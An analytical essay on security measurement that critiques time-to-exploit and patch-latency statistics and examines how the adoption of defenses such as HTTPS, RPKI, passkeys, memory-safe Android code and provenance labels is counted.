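A patch protects users only once they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw, and it is negative if exploitation came first. Patch latency is the number of days from the release of a patch to its installation on the affected systems. Mandiant and Google publish the best-known figures for time-to-exploit. Their average fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated -7 days in 2025. A patch released a week after the first attack can still protect most of the systems that need it, so a negative average doesn't necessarily mean that patches arrive too late to matter. The average can also fall without any attacker working faster.

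### What Google's average measures

Each figure is a mean across flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The table uses Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws* for the years up to 2022, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* for 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* for 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Mean time-to-exploit | Flaws in the sample | Share that were zero-days | Source |
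|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2019 | 63 days | Not given | Not given | Duo |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | Not given | 61% | Duo |
| 2021 to 2022 | 32 days | 246 | 62% | Duo |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% | CPO Magazine |
| 2024 | -1 day | Not given | Not given | Help Net Security |
| 2025 | -7 days (estimate) | Not given | Not given | Help Net Security |

Mandiant's count of zero-days excludes products that their makers no longer support, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum. The other flaws in the sample are n-days, which attackers first exploited after the patch came out. Zero-days enter the mean time-to-exploit as negative numbers, so the way Mandiant dates them affects the result. Seven of the 246 flaws from 2021 and 2022 had no patch, and Mandiant counted the time for each only to the end of its year. Duo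 reports that without this rule, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32.

The dates of first exploitation are also rough. Public reports often give only a month or a quarter, in which case Mandiant assumes the latest plausible day. Exploitation therefore probably begins earlier than the recorded dates. If public reports become more precise, the mean time-to-exploit will fall even if attackers get no faster.

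The figure for 2025 is the least settled. Mandiant published it in March 2026, so it could include a flaw disclosed in December only if attackers exploited the flaw within about three months. Of the 93 n-days from 2021 and 2022, attackers first exploited 23 more than six months after disclosure. Adding similarly late cases as they turn up would raise the mean for 2025.

### How the mix of flaws moves the mean

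Suppose that attackers exploit 100 flaws in a year. Forty are zero-days that they exploit 30 days before the patch, and 60 are n-days that they exploit 30 days after it. The next year there are 55 zero-days and 45 n-days, with the same timing. The two means are

$$\frac{40(-30)+60(30)}{100}=+6 \qquad\qquad \frac{55(-30)+45(30)}{100}=-3$$

The mean has gone from positive to negative although neither group changed. The median would be worse, because it would jump from +30 to -30. Zero-days already made up 61% of Mandiant's sample in 2020 and early 2021, so attackers exploited the median flaw in that period before it was patched. *The find-fix asymmetry*, xm4ch1ne's online chart of exploitation and repair times, treats Mandiant's mean as a median that only recently turned negative.

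Mandiant's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the actual fall came from the changing mix of zero-days and n-days. Between 2021–2022 and 2023, the mean time-to-exploit fell by 27 days and the share of zero-days rose from 62% to 70%. If attackers exploited zero-days 10 days before the patch on average, they must have exploited n-days about 100 days after it in the earlier period to produce an overall mean of 32. Changing only the shares gives a mean of about 23 days, so the mix would explain 9 of the 27 days. If attackers exploited zero-days 30 days before the patch, the mix would explain 13. In either case, changes in timing would explain at least half of the fall.

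The n-day figures suggest that much of the drop in time-to-exploit was real. The share of n-days that attackers exploited within a month of the patch rose from about 31% in 2021–2022 to 56% in 2023, while the share first exploited after more than six months fell from 25% to 5%. CPO Magazine points out that some of this change could come from better detection rather than faster attacks.

A rise in the share of zero-days probably helped to lower the mean time-to-exploit again in 2025. *Time to next exploit* (Robinson, 2025), a study for the security firm WithSecure, found that exploited flaws appeared 23% more often in the first five months of 2025 than in 2024, and exploited zero-days 46% more often, so the zero-day share rose by almost a fifth. The share has moved differently in other samples. In Rapid7's *2022 Vulnerability Intelligence Report*, which looks at flaws behind widespread attacks,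 it fell from 52% in 2021 to 43% in 2022, while in Mandiant's sample it barely changed.

In 2026 the mix has shifted the other way, toward n-days. From January to August, attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month, up from 8 in 2025, according to Help Net Security. The monthly total for all exploited flaws rose from 10.6 to 17.6, so the share of zero-days fell from about 75% to 62% and the number of n-days more than doubled. This could make the headline figure misleading in the opposite direction. For example, if attackers exploited zero-days 20 days before the patch in both years but cut their time on n-days from 30 days after the patch to 20, the mean would rise from about -8 days to -5. That would look like an improvement for defenders, even though attackers exploited more than twice as many patched flaws and did so faster.

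An analyst should therefore track the number of zero-days and the timing of n-days as separate indicators. Zero-day counts should also be dated, because Google revises them. For 2023, *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave 97, SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* gave 98, and TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* gave 100. The count for 2024 has risen from 75 to 78. Comparing the first figure for a new year with the revised figure for an earlier one will slightly understate growth.

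### Figures that are not Mandiant's

Several numbers attributed to Mandiant come from elsewhere. Claw Times, a news site, cites *M-Trends 2026* for a fall in time-to-exploit from more than 700 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Those values match the ones in *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* by Flashpoint, a security firm that counts from the disclosure of a flaw rather than from the patch. The mistake is easy to miss because Mandiant also reported 44 days, but for 2020 and early 2021. Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44* lists Flashpoint's yearly averages for 2020 through 2025 as 745, 518, 405, 296, 115 and 44 days.

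That steep, regular fall may be an artifact of how long each year's flaws have been observed. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, those from 2020 have had more than five years for late exploitation to show up, while those from 2025 have had about one. Suppose attackers' first use of a flaw is always spread evenly over the four years after disclosure. An analyst would calculate an average time-to-exploit of two years for flaws disclosed four years ago and six months for flaws disclosed one year ago, even though attackers had not become faster. Counting only exploitation within 12 months of disclosure, for every year's flaws, would remove the effect.

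Flashpoint also reports that n-days make up over 80% of known exploited vulnerabilities, whereas Mandiant's figure for 2023 is 30%. The two firms define "n-day" differently. Flashpoint counts any publicly known flaw that an organization has not yet fixed, including one that began as a zero-day.

According to Claw Times, attackers exploit 28.3% of all newly cataloged vulnerabilities within 24 hours. That can't be right, since Google has seen attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, whether within 24 hours or later. The figure may originally have been a share of exploited flaws, but its origin can't be traced, so it doesn't belong in a comparison. Sources also misdate figures. Cloud Security Alliance's *Mean Time to Breach* assigns Mandiant's average time-to-exploit of five days to 2024, the year Mandiant published it, although the flaws were from 2023.

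Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) offers a better cross-check. It measures the time from a flaw's publication to its entry in KEV, CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. This measure partly reflects how quickly CISA updates its catalog, but it moved in the same direction as Mandiant's series.

### How long installation takes

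The figures for patching are more scattered. According to xm4ch1ne, the security testing company Edgescan reports that organizations took an average of 54.81 days in 2025 to fix high and critical flaws in web applications and the interfaces between them. The same writer puts the range since 2019 at roughly 48 to 76 days, with no clear trend. Analytics Drift, a technology site, cites 74 days from Edgescan's previous report. Edgescan publishes separate averages for different kinds of systems, so the 74-day and 54.81-day figures may not be comparable.

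A survey by Automox, which sells patching software, suggests much faster patching. Half of organizations said they took five or more days to patch or could not say how long they took, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, so the other half must have claimed less than five days. Companies probably overestimate their own speed, but the systems also differ. The survey covers endpoints such as laptops, which often update themselves, while many flaws in web applications are in a company's own code, where a programmer has to write the fix. Programmers also have to write the fixes for the flaws behind Veracode's median of 243 days. None of these figures cleanly measures how long users take to install a patch that someone else has released.

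Average patch times also often leave out systems that nobody has patched, because they are calculated from closed tickets, and security teams usually close the ticket for a flaw only after the repair. For example, a company with 100 affected machines might patch 40 on day 10 and 20 on day 40, and leave the other 40 unpatched. Its closed-ticket average would be 20 days. If it patched 20 more machines on day 365, the average would rise to 106 days, even though the company would be safer than it was the day before.

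A survival curve handles this correctly. It gives the share of systems still unpatched on each day after the release:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

$n_i$ is the number of systems that are still unpatched and under observation just before day $t_i$, and $d_i$ is the number patched on that day. In the example, the curve drops to 60% on day 10 and to 40% on day 40 ($0.6 \times (1-20/60)$), then stays flat until day 365. If the company retires an unpatched machine on day 20, later values of $n_i$ exclude it, but it never counts as patched.

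The median is the day on which the curve reaches 50%. Here that is day 40, twice the closed-ticket average. A company that has not patched half its machines has no median yet, and should report that instead of a number. Even a correct median doesn't show how many machines stay unpatched for much longer. Of two companies with a median of 40 days, one might have 2% of its machines unpatched after a year and the other 40%. A better measure to publish is the share unpatched at several fixed points, such as 7, 30, 90 and 365 days.

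Analytics Drift also reports, crediting Mandiant, that large companies never fix 45% of their vulnerabilities. A study can show only that a flaw was still open when the study ended, not that it will never be fixed. The figure can't go into a survival curve without the length of follow-up and a firmer attribution.

### Combining the two clocks

Suppose that organizations patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days, so that the share still unpatched after $t$ days is $2^{-t/30}$. Let exploitation begin on day $T$. A system's exposure is the number of days on which it is unpatched while attackers are using the flaw. Averaged over all systems, this is

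$$E(T)=\int_T^{\infty}2^{-t/30}\,dt=\frac{30}{\ln 2}\,2^{-T/30}\qquad\text{for } T\ge 0$$

If exploitation starts before the patch exists, every system is exposed until the release, and the average becomes $|T| + 30/\ln 2$. The last column of the table gives the average for organizations that patch twice as fast.

| Exploitation begins | Systems unpatched on that day | Average exposure, half patched every 30 days | Average exposure, half patched every 15 days |
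|---|---|---|---|
| Day 63 | 23% | 10 days | 1 day |
| Day 5 | 89% | 39 days | 17 days |
| Day -7 | 100% | 50 days | 29 days |

Patching twice as fast prevents more days of exposure when exploitation begins earlier, but a smaller share of the total. It removes about 9 days per system (88%) when exploitation begins on day 63, and about 22 days (43%) when it begins a week before the patch. It can't remove the exposure during that week, which depends on how soon the vendor releases a patch. According to Duo, vendors patched 101 of the 153 zero-days from 2021 and 2022 within a week of the first known exploitation.

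A patch can still prevent attacks when it is released after exploitation has begun. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited ToolShell, a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited it after Microsoft released patches in late July. Organizations that patched immediately could have kept out those three. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US and four English-speaking allies, which found that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure and that its usefulness declines over time.

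Attackers' two years of success also suggests that the formula can underestimate exposure. If organizations really patched half of the remaining systems every 30 days, only about one system in 4,600 would still be open after a year, and attackers would soon run out of targets. Some organizations must therefore be patching far later or not at all. If 10% of systems are never patched and the rest follow the 30-day rule, average exposure over the first year rises from 39 days to 71 for a flaw that attackers exploit from day 5. The never-patched systems account for about half of those 71 days.

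The rows of the table also describe 2018, 2023 and 2025 poorly. The early averages combined zero-days with n-days that attackers took months to exploit, so few flaws were exploited near the average time. If attackers exploited zero-days 10 days before the patch, as assumed earlier, 62% of flaws in the 2021–2022 sample were exploited at day -10 and 38% at about day 100. In the 2023 sample, 70% were exploited at day -10 and 30% at about day 40. Calculating exposure for each group and then averaging gives 35 days for 2021–2022 and 42 for 2023, an increase of about a fifth. Putting the two overall means into the formula gives 21 and 39 days, nearly a doubling. Calculating exposure flaw by flaw would avoid this problem, but it requires the underlying data.

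Even a perfect exposure figure would cover only some intrusions. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Voice phishing, which patching does little against, accounted for another 11%.

### What faster exploitation means

xm4ch1ne plots Mandiant's time-to-exploit against Edgescan's repair time and dates attackers' advantage from about 2020, when the lines cross. The crossing is less significant than it looks. Under the 30-day rule the mean time to patch is 43 days, and 37% of systems are still open on day 43. So when exploitation arrives exactly at the mean, attackers already have plenty of targets, and nothing special happens as it moves a little earlier. The lines also describe different flaws, since Mandiant's covers those that attackers exploited and Edgescan's covers those that its tests found.

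Healey and Jain take the fall from 63 days to 5 as a good sign. They suggest that companies may now patch so quickly that attackers have to use a new flaw before it loses its value. Mandiant's work gives this some support, since, according to CPO Magazine, it includes evidence that attackers deliberately move faster to beat expected patching cycles. But attackers would want to beat the patching cycle whether or not it had become shorter. The explanation also doesn't apply to the part of the fall that came from a larger share of zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists.

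Whether systems appear to have become safer depends on which patching data one uses. Healey and Jain use Cobalt's median repair time, which fell from 112 days to 37. If organizations patch half of their remaining unpatched systems in each median repair period, average exposure falls from 109 days, when exploitation began on day 63, to 54 days, when it began on day -1. If the average repair time instead stayed at Edgescan's figure of about 55 days throughout, exposure rises from 17 days to 56. The final figures are similar, and the trends differ because the two calculations assume different patching speeds for 2018. Neither company measures how long ordinary organizations take to install vendors' patches.

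Better data could separate the explanations.

| Measurement | If faster patching makes attackers hurry | If attackers have simply become faster |
|---|---|---|
| Patch latency on the same group of systems | Falls before time-to-exploit does | Stays flat, or falls afterward |
| Time-to-exploit for n-days, by product | Falls most for products that users patch fastest | Also falls for products that users patch slowly |
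| Share of vulnerable systems that attackers break into, per flaw | Falls | Rises |

The comparison by product may be the easiest to make. Browsers usually update themselves, while companies often leave VPN devices and routers unpatched for months. If attackers have sped up just as much on routers as on browsers, the rush to exploit flaws before they are patched is a weak explanation. The share of vulnerable systems that attackers break into is the most useful of these measurements for judging whether defense is gaining, but it is harder to obtain because it requires both an internet-wide count of vulnerable machines and a reliable count of victims. Defenders can be patching faster while attackers speed up even more, so both explanations can be partly true.

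### How much of the change AI explains

Most of the fall in time-to-exploit came too early for AI to be the main cause. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between its first value and its latest, and 58 days of that fall had occurred by its figure for 2023 vulnerabilities. Rapid7's data show an even earlier change. In 2022, attackers exploited 56% of the vulnerabilities in its sample within a week of disclosure. According to TechTarget, that was an 87% rise over 2020, which implies a 2020 share of about 30%. ChatGPT was not released to the public until the end of November 2022.

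AI may have contributed to the fall in time-to-exploit in 2024 and 2025, but so may changes in the mix of vulnerabilities and cooperation between attackers. Google reports that espionage groups linked to China have become better at developing exploits quickly and passing them to otherwise separate groups, which has greatly shortened the gap between disclosure and mass exploitation. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 to be the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. That judgment is about breaches as a whole, so AI could still have sped up the writing of some exploits.

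The case that AI is shortening time-to-exploit is stronger in 2026. Comparing old and new versions of a program to find what a patch fixed is slow work for people, but it suits a language model because there is relatively little code to read. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's view that attackers now use AI for this work and that this leaves organizations less time to patch. The exploit_agent system that Google reported in November worked this way. Four days before that report, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that attackers have used against banks and government departments.

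These cases show that AI can speed up exploitation, but they don't show how much it has changed the totals. In its September study, Google said only that it was "possible" that attackers were finding AI more useful for exploiting n-days than for discovering zero-days, according to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026). Monthly disclosures also doubled in 2026, which gave attackers more vulnerabilities to choose from. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on one month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that there were 22 in August, and without them the monthly average for 2026 would be between 9 and 10, slightly above the 2025 average of 8.

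Faster exploit writing also doesn't always lead to faster attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, Mandiant found no consistent relationship between when an exploit for a 2023 flaw was publicly released and when attackers used it. If attackers often wait even when they can download a working exploit for free, something other than the difficulty of writing one must be delaying them.

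AI can also shorten time-to-exploit when only defenders use it. Hacktron's AI agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week, Help Net Security reports. The attackers may not have used AI. Google found that half of the flaws it identified as probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code on a remote machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. If AI leads defenders to disclose more of the flaws that attackers most want, the average time-to-exploit could fall. Google treats the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator rather than an established trend.

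A direct test would compare products where AI should help attackers a lot with products where it should help less. For example, anyone can compare two versions of an open-source web program, but the software inside a network device may be hard to extract. Suppose that between 2024 and 2026 the median time-to-exploit for n-days fell from 20 days to 8 for open-source web programs, and from 25 days to 21 for network devices. Attackers' general speed-up would account for about 4 days of the fall for web programs, leaving 8 days that AI might explain. The estimate would be rough because, at the 2026 rate, Google records only 6 or 7 n-days a month, or about 80 a year across all products, and only some would fall into either group.

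## Measuring how widely a defense is in use

A patch removes one flaw, while defenses such as encrypted connections or logins that a scammer can't steal protect against whole kinds of attack. An analyst needs to know how widely each of these defenses is used. Estimates depend heavily on who counts and what they count, even for a defense as well measured as encrypted web traffic.

### One adoption figure in detail

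HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops someone on the same network from reading a page or replacing it with a malicious one. Thompson, Acer and colleagues report in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that the share of page visits in Google's Chrome browser that use HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The share has barely changed since then, including in the period since 2023.

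Google collects the data from Chrome users who choose to share usage statistics, according to its *Transparency Report*. The figure therefore leaves out other browsers, mobile apps and Chrome users who keep their statistics private. It counts visits rather than websites, so it provides little information about the many small sites that few people open.

The denominator also includes visits to private addresses, such as a company's intranet or the settings page of a home router. Getting a certificate for such an address is complicated, and an attacker has to be on the local network to exploit a missing one. Excluding these visits raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. An analyst who saw only the 84% figure might conclude that one page in six on the public web is still unencrypted.

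The percentage also doesn't show what happens when a site lacks HTTPS. A defense can be available, switched on or enforced. HTTPS is available if the site supports it and switched on if the visit uses it. It comes close to being enforced if the browser warns users and needs their permission before opening an unencrypted page. Chrome has offered these warnings since 2022, but only to users who turned them on. Google planned to enable them in April 2026 for more than a billion users of its enhanced protection, then make them the default for public sites in October. This change could make users considerably safer even if the HTTPS percentage barely changes.

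The last few percent matter because an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit. If 2% of visits are unencrypted and someone opens 50 pages a day, the chance of at least one unencrypted visit that day is 64% ($1-0.98^{50}$), assuming visits are independent, which they probably aren't. When Google tried Chrome's warnings about unencrypted sites on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one a week, although Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly.

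### Sites, visits or traffic

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 websites carry 80% of all traffic, and only those 10 adopt a defense. Coverage is then 1% of sites and 80% of traffic. If the other 990 adopt it and the big ten don't, coverage is 99% of sites and 20% of traffic. Both are cases of the same formula:

$$C_w=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if site $i$ has the defense and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the site's weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the share of sites, and setting each to the site's traffic gives the share of traffic. Real differences between weightings are smaller but still large enough to mislead. Google (2016) reported that in November 2016, Chrome's desktop users loaded just over half of their pages over HTTPS but spent two thirds of their browsing time on such pages.

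The right way to weight adoption depends on the threat. Weighting by traffic is sensible for judging how much an eavesdropper could collect, but for a criminal who wants any poorly protected shop, each shop should count once. Weighting by traffic also understates the importance of some services that use very little of it, such as the system that translates website names into addresses.

### Internet routes

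The networks that make up the internet announce to one another which blocks of addresses they can reach. A false announcement, whether a mistake or an attack, can send traffic to the wrong place. For the defense against this, called RPKI, to work, the holder of a block must publish a signed authorization naming the network allowed to announce it, and other networks must reject announcements that conflict with that authorization.

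Anyone can check the first half, because the authorizations are public. In early 2022, about a third of routes for IPv4, the older type of internet address, had a valid authorization, according to Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*. The share passed 50% on May 1, 2024. By traffic, it was already just over 50% in 2022 and reached 70.3% in 2024, because many of the largest content companies and internet providers had adopted early. The traffic figures come from data held by Kentik, a network monitoring company, so they depend on which networks share data with it. By February 2026 the share of routes was 60.3%, up about six points in a year, as APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports. (APNIC manages internet addresses for Asia and the Pacific.)

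The choice of unit also affects measured growth. According to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026), the number of authorizations rose 23% in 2025, more than twice the 10% rise in the number of distinct IPv4 addresses they covered.

The second half of the defense, rejecting invalid routes, has spread much less. Of the points from which APNIC's researchers test the internet, 26.6% reject invalid routes, and the figure for the Asia-Pacific region is 13.2%. Network operators publish authorizations first because doing so is easy and carries little risk, while a filtering mistake can cut off legitimate traffic. But a few large networks carry traffic for many smaller ones, and most of these large networks now filter. Invalid routes therefore rarely reach more than a third of the internet, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. That share is arguably the best of these measures for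 judging protection, because it records how far a false announcement spreads.

All of these measures miss some attacks. A router checks only whether the announced path ends in the right network and whether the block is an allowed size, as Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* explains. An attacker who forges a path ending in the rightful network can pass the check, and the statistics still count that route as covered. Attackers can also target the authorizations themselves. In January 2024, an intruder logged in to an account of the Spanish operator Orange with a leaked password, "ripeadmin", and altered its authorizations so that many of its genuine routes looked invalid. The filtering worked as designed, and one route's reach fell below 20%.

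### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, which the user unlocks with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. The key works only on the legitimate website, so a fake login page can't collect it. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, introduced them in 2022, so there is no meaningful baseline for 2023, though there are plenty of figures for 2026.

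FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports surveys of 11,000 consumers and 1,400 decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees, in ten countries. FIDO's Passkey Index uses data from 15 consumer services, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* (2026). FIDO and the identity company HID also surveyed 500 IT and security decision-makers in five countries, according to Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026) reports the password manager Dashlane's analysis of its own users' logins.

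| What counts as adoption | Denominator | Share in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being somewhere on the path to passkeys | Organizations in five countries | 93% | Biometric Update |
| Being able to create a passkey | Active accounts at the Index's services | 90% | Biometric Update |
| Having enabled at least one | Consumers in ten countries | 75% | FIDO Alliance |
| Deploying, piloting or rolling out | Larger organizations in ten countries | 68% | FIDO Alliance |
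| Storing at least one | Dashlane users | 57% | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Having one enrolled | Active accounts at the Index's services | 38% | Biometric Update |
| Signing in with one | Successful sign-ins at the Index's services | 36% | Biometric Update |
| Signing in with one | Dashlane users' logins to Google | 28% | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Having deployed at scale | Organizations in five countries | 13% | Biometric Update |

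These numbers are consistent because they measure different things. Someone with passkeys on two accounts and passwords on fifty counts as an adopter in the consumer survey, while the sign-in figures reflect how often people use passkeys. The share of sign-ins is a better measure of exposure to phishing, but it still overstates protection, because a scammer can ask for the password if an account with a passkey also accepts one. The best indicator would be the share of accounts that no longer accept a password. That share is probably small, since nine of the 13 services that answered FIDO's question were still planning to introduce passwordless accounts within the next 12 months.

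Growth in passkey use is harder to establish than its current level. FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) put passkeys at 26% of sign-ins, ten points lower than in 2026. But nine companies took part in 2025 and 15 in 2026, and the 2026 figure counts only successful sign-ins. Passkey sign-ins succeed 93% of the time and other methods 78%. If those rates held at every service, 36% of successful sign-ins would correspond to about 32% of attempts, so up to four of the ten points could come from this difference in wording. The success rate of other methods also rose from 63% to 78% between the two reports, which suggests a change in participants or definitions more than an improvement in users' ability to sign in.

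The consumer survey has a similar problem. According to BetaNews' *Research confirms consumers are turning to passkeys to protect their accounts*, FIDO surveyed just over 1,300 people in five countries in 2025 and reported that 74% knew of passkeys and 69% had enabled one. Identity Week's *FIDO Alliance champions widespread passkey adoption on World Passkey Day 2025* (2025) suggests that the 69% may refer only to people who knew of passkeys. If so, about 51% of all respondents had enabled one, and the rise to 75% is 24 points instead of six.

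Dashlane's series is more consistent, because one company measures the same thing each year. The share of its users with at least one passkey rose from 40% to 57%. But its users have chosen to pay attention to passwords, and Dashlane can't see passkeys that they keep with Apple or Google. FIDO estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use, up from "over 4 billion" in early 2026 according to Biometric Update's *FIDO's Andrew Shikiar predicts the triumph of wallets in 2026* (2026). That estimate has no denominator, and one person can have several passkeys, so it doesn't show how many people use them.

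The same questions apply to multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, but it also matters what the second proof is. A scammer can persuade someone to read out a code from a text message, so a company that says 90% of its accounts use multi-factor login could still have most of them open to phishing.

### Memory-safe code in Android

Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or write memory they shouldn't, and attackers have long used these memory-safety flaws to take control of devices. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them, and Google began to favor such languages for new Android code around 2019. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share fell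 below 20% in 2025.

Part of this fall in the share comes from a rise in other flaws. Dark Reading reports 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and a projected 36 for 2024, about half the 2023 number. Combined with the percentages, these counts imply that other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114. Had they stayed at 70, the 2024 share would have been 34% instead of 24%. The decline in memory-safety flaws is still very large, but the count is a cleaner measure of it than the share.

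Both series measure a result of adoption. Adoption itself could be measured by the share of code in memory-safe languages, which looks much less impressive. Google (2024) acknowledged that most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Flaws fell anyway because they are concentrated in new code, and Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ in the first three quarters of 2025. A measure that counted every line equally would have missed most of the benefit.

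Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has about 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, against roughly 1,000 for Android's C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in 5 million lines. With only one flaw counted, chance alone gives the estimate a 95% interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. Researchers have had less time to search the Rust code, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

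Google's figures describe the code it writes, but many phones run older versions. In November 2026, 43.6% of active Android devices ran versions too old to receive security fixes, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). The most serious flaw fixed that month was a memory-safety error in a component from 2017. The 2025 share also predates this year's surge in vulnerabilities found with AI. If AI tools find many old errors in C++ code, the share could rise again even as new code gets safer.

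### Content provenance labels

C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits to a photo, video or sound file. The record can help a viewer recognize a genuine news photograph or learn that a program generated an image. Its coverage is hard to measure because nobody sees all the files in circulation. A camera maker knows how many of its cameras can sign photos but not what happens to the photos. A social network can count the records on files that its users upload, but not on files elsewhere.

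A label also has to pass through several steps before a viewer sees it. The device or program must support the standard, the user must leave it switched on, and the platform must keep the label when it compresses the file and then display it. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of new images come from tools that support the standard, 50% of those carry a label, and platforms preserve 40% of the labels and display 50% of what they preserve, then viewers see a label on 3% of new images. The number of companies that back C2PA does not measure how often the later steps succeed.

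Platforms could measure the final share by taking a random sample of the images people view and counting how many show a valid label. Outside testers could measure two of the steps without any platform's help by uploading labeled files and recording which platforms keep the label. Until someone publishes such figures regularly, the current value and the trend since 2023 are unknown. A missing label isn't evidence that an image is fake, since most cameras in use can't add one.

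### Why early adoption is a poor guide to the ceiling

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users prove harder to reach. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

$$A(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}}$$

$A(t)$ is the share that has adopted by time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling that adoption approaches, $r$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is when adoption reaches half the ceiling. For any assumed ceiling, $\ln\frac{A}{K-A}$ plotted against time should be a straight line with slope $r$. An analyst can try a range of ceilings, fit a line for each, and keep every ceiling that fits about as well as the best one. To check the curve, the analyst can leave out the last two years of data and see whether it predicts them.

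Early data are usually consistent with a wide range of ceilings. Well before the midpoint, the curve is approximately $Ke^{r(t-t_0)}$, which is exponential growth, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives nearly the same values as a low ceiling with an early one. The table compares two hypothetical defenses that both start at 1%.

| Year | Ceiling 100%, $r = 0.50$ | Ceiling 30%, $r = 0.53$ |
|---|---|---|
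| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |

No real survey could tell them apart in the first three years.

Data from around the midpoint give better estimates of the ceiling, but these are still sensitive to small errors. A logistic curve through the three values for internet routes (a third in early 2022, 50% in May 2024 and 60.3% in February 2026) has a ceiling of about 73%. But "a third" is rounded, and the ceiling is about 69% if the true share was 31%, or about 79% if it was 35%. South East Asia had already reached 92.4%, which is also good reason to doubt any ceiling in that range.

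Then, between April and July 2026, China's national registry published authorizations for the country's main internet providers. Kentik reports that coverage of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81%, and coverage in the whole APNIC region rose from 55% to 77%. A smooth curve can't predict a jump like this because it assumes many adopters who decide separately, and here a few large organizations made most of the difference. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) had already calculated in *ru-RPKI-ready* that action by only ten organizations could raise global coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6, the newer type of address. For a defense like this, a list of the largest organizations that haven't adopted it is a better forecasting tool than a curve.

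Short-term forecasts can still be accurate. In 2023, Madory and Snijders projected the steady growth in route coverage forward a year and predicted that coverage would pass 50% in May 2024. It did so on May 1, earlier than most of the specialists they polled had expected.

### Defenses that report nothing

Browsers and routers produce records of their use, but classroom air purifiers and germicidal lamps, which use ultraviolet light to inactivate airborne viruses, usually don't. For these devices, analysts have to rely on sales, surveys and building standards, each of which measures a step that comes before people are protected.

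Sales figures can differ from the number of units in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 400,000 classrooms and its schools have bought 100,000 air purifiers, which suggests 25% coverage. If 60% of the purifiers are still in a classroom and half of those are running when someone checks, coverage is at most 7.5%, and less if some rooms have two. But coverage could also be higher than sales suggest, because some schools filter air through their central ventilation or build their own purifiers from fans and filters. Building standards are an even less direct measure of use, because they usually apply only to new or renovated buildings and adopting one doesn't guarantee that anyone replaces the filters.

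Surveys measure actual use more directly, but some recipients don't reply. Suppose an agency writes to the managers of 1,000 buildings, 300 reply, and 60 of those report having germicidal lamps. Counting every missing reply as a "no" gives 6%. Leaving out the missing replies gives 20%, which is correct only if lamps are equally common in the other 700 buildings. Without that assumption, coverage could be anywhere from 6% to 76%. The agency could narrow the range cheaply by visiting 50 of those 700 buildings, chosen at random.

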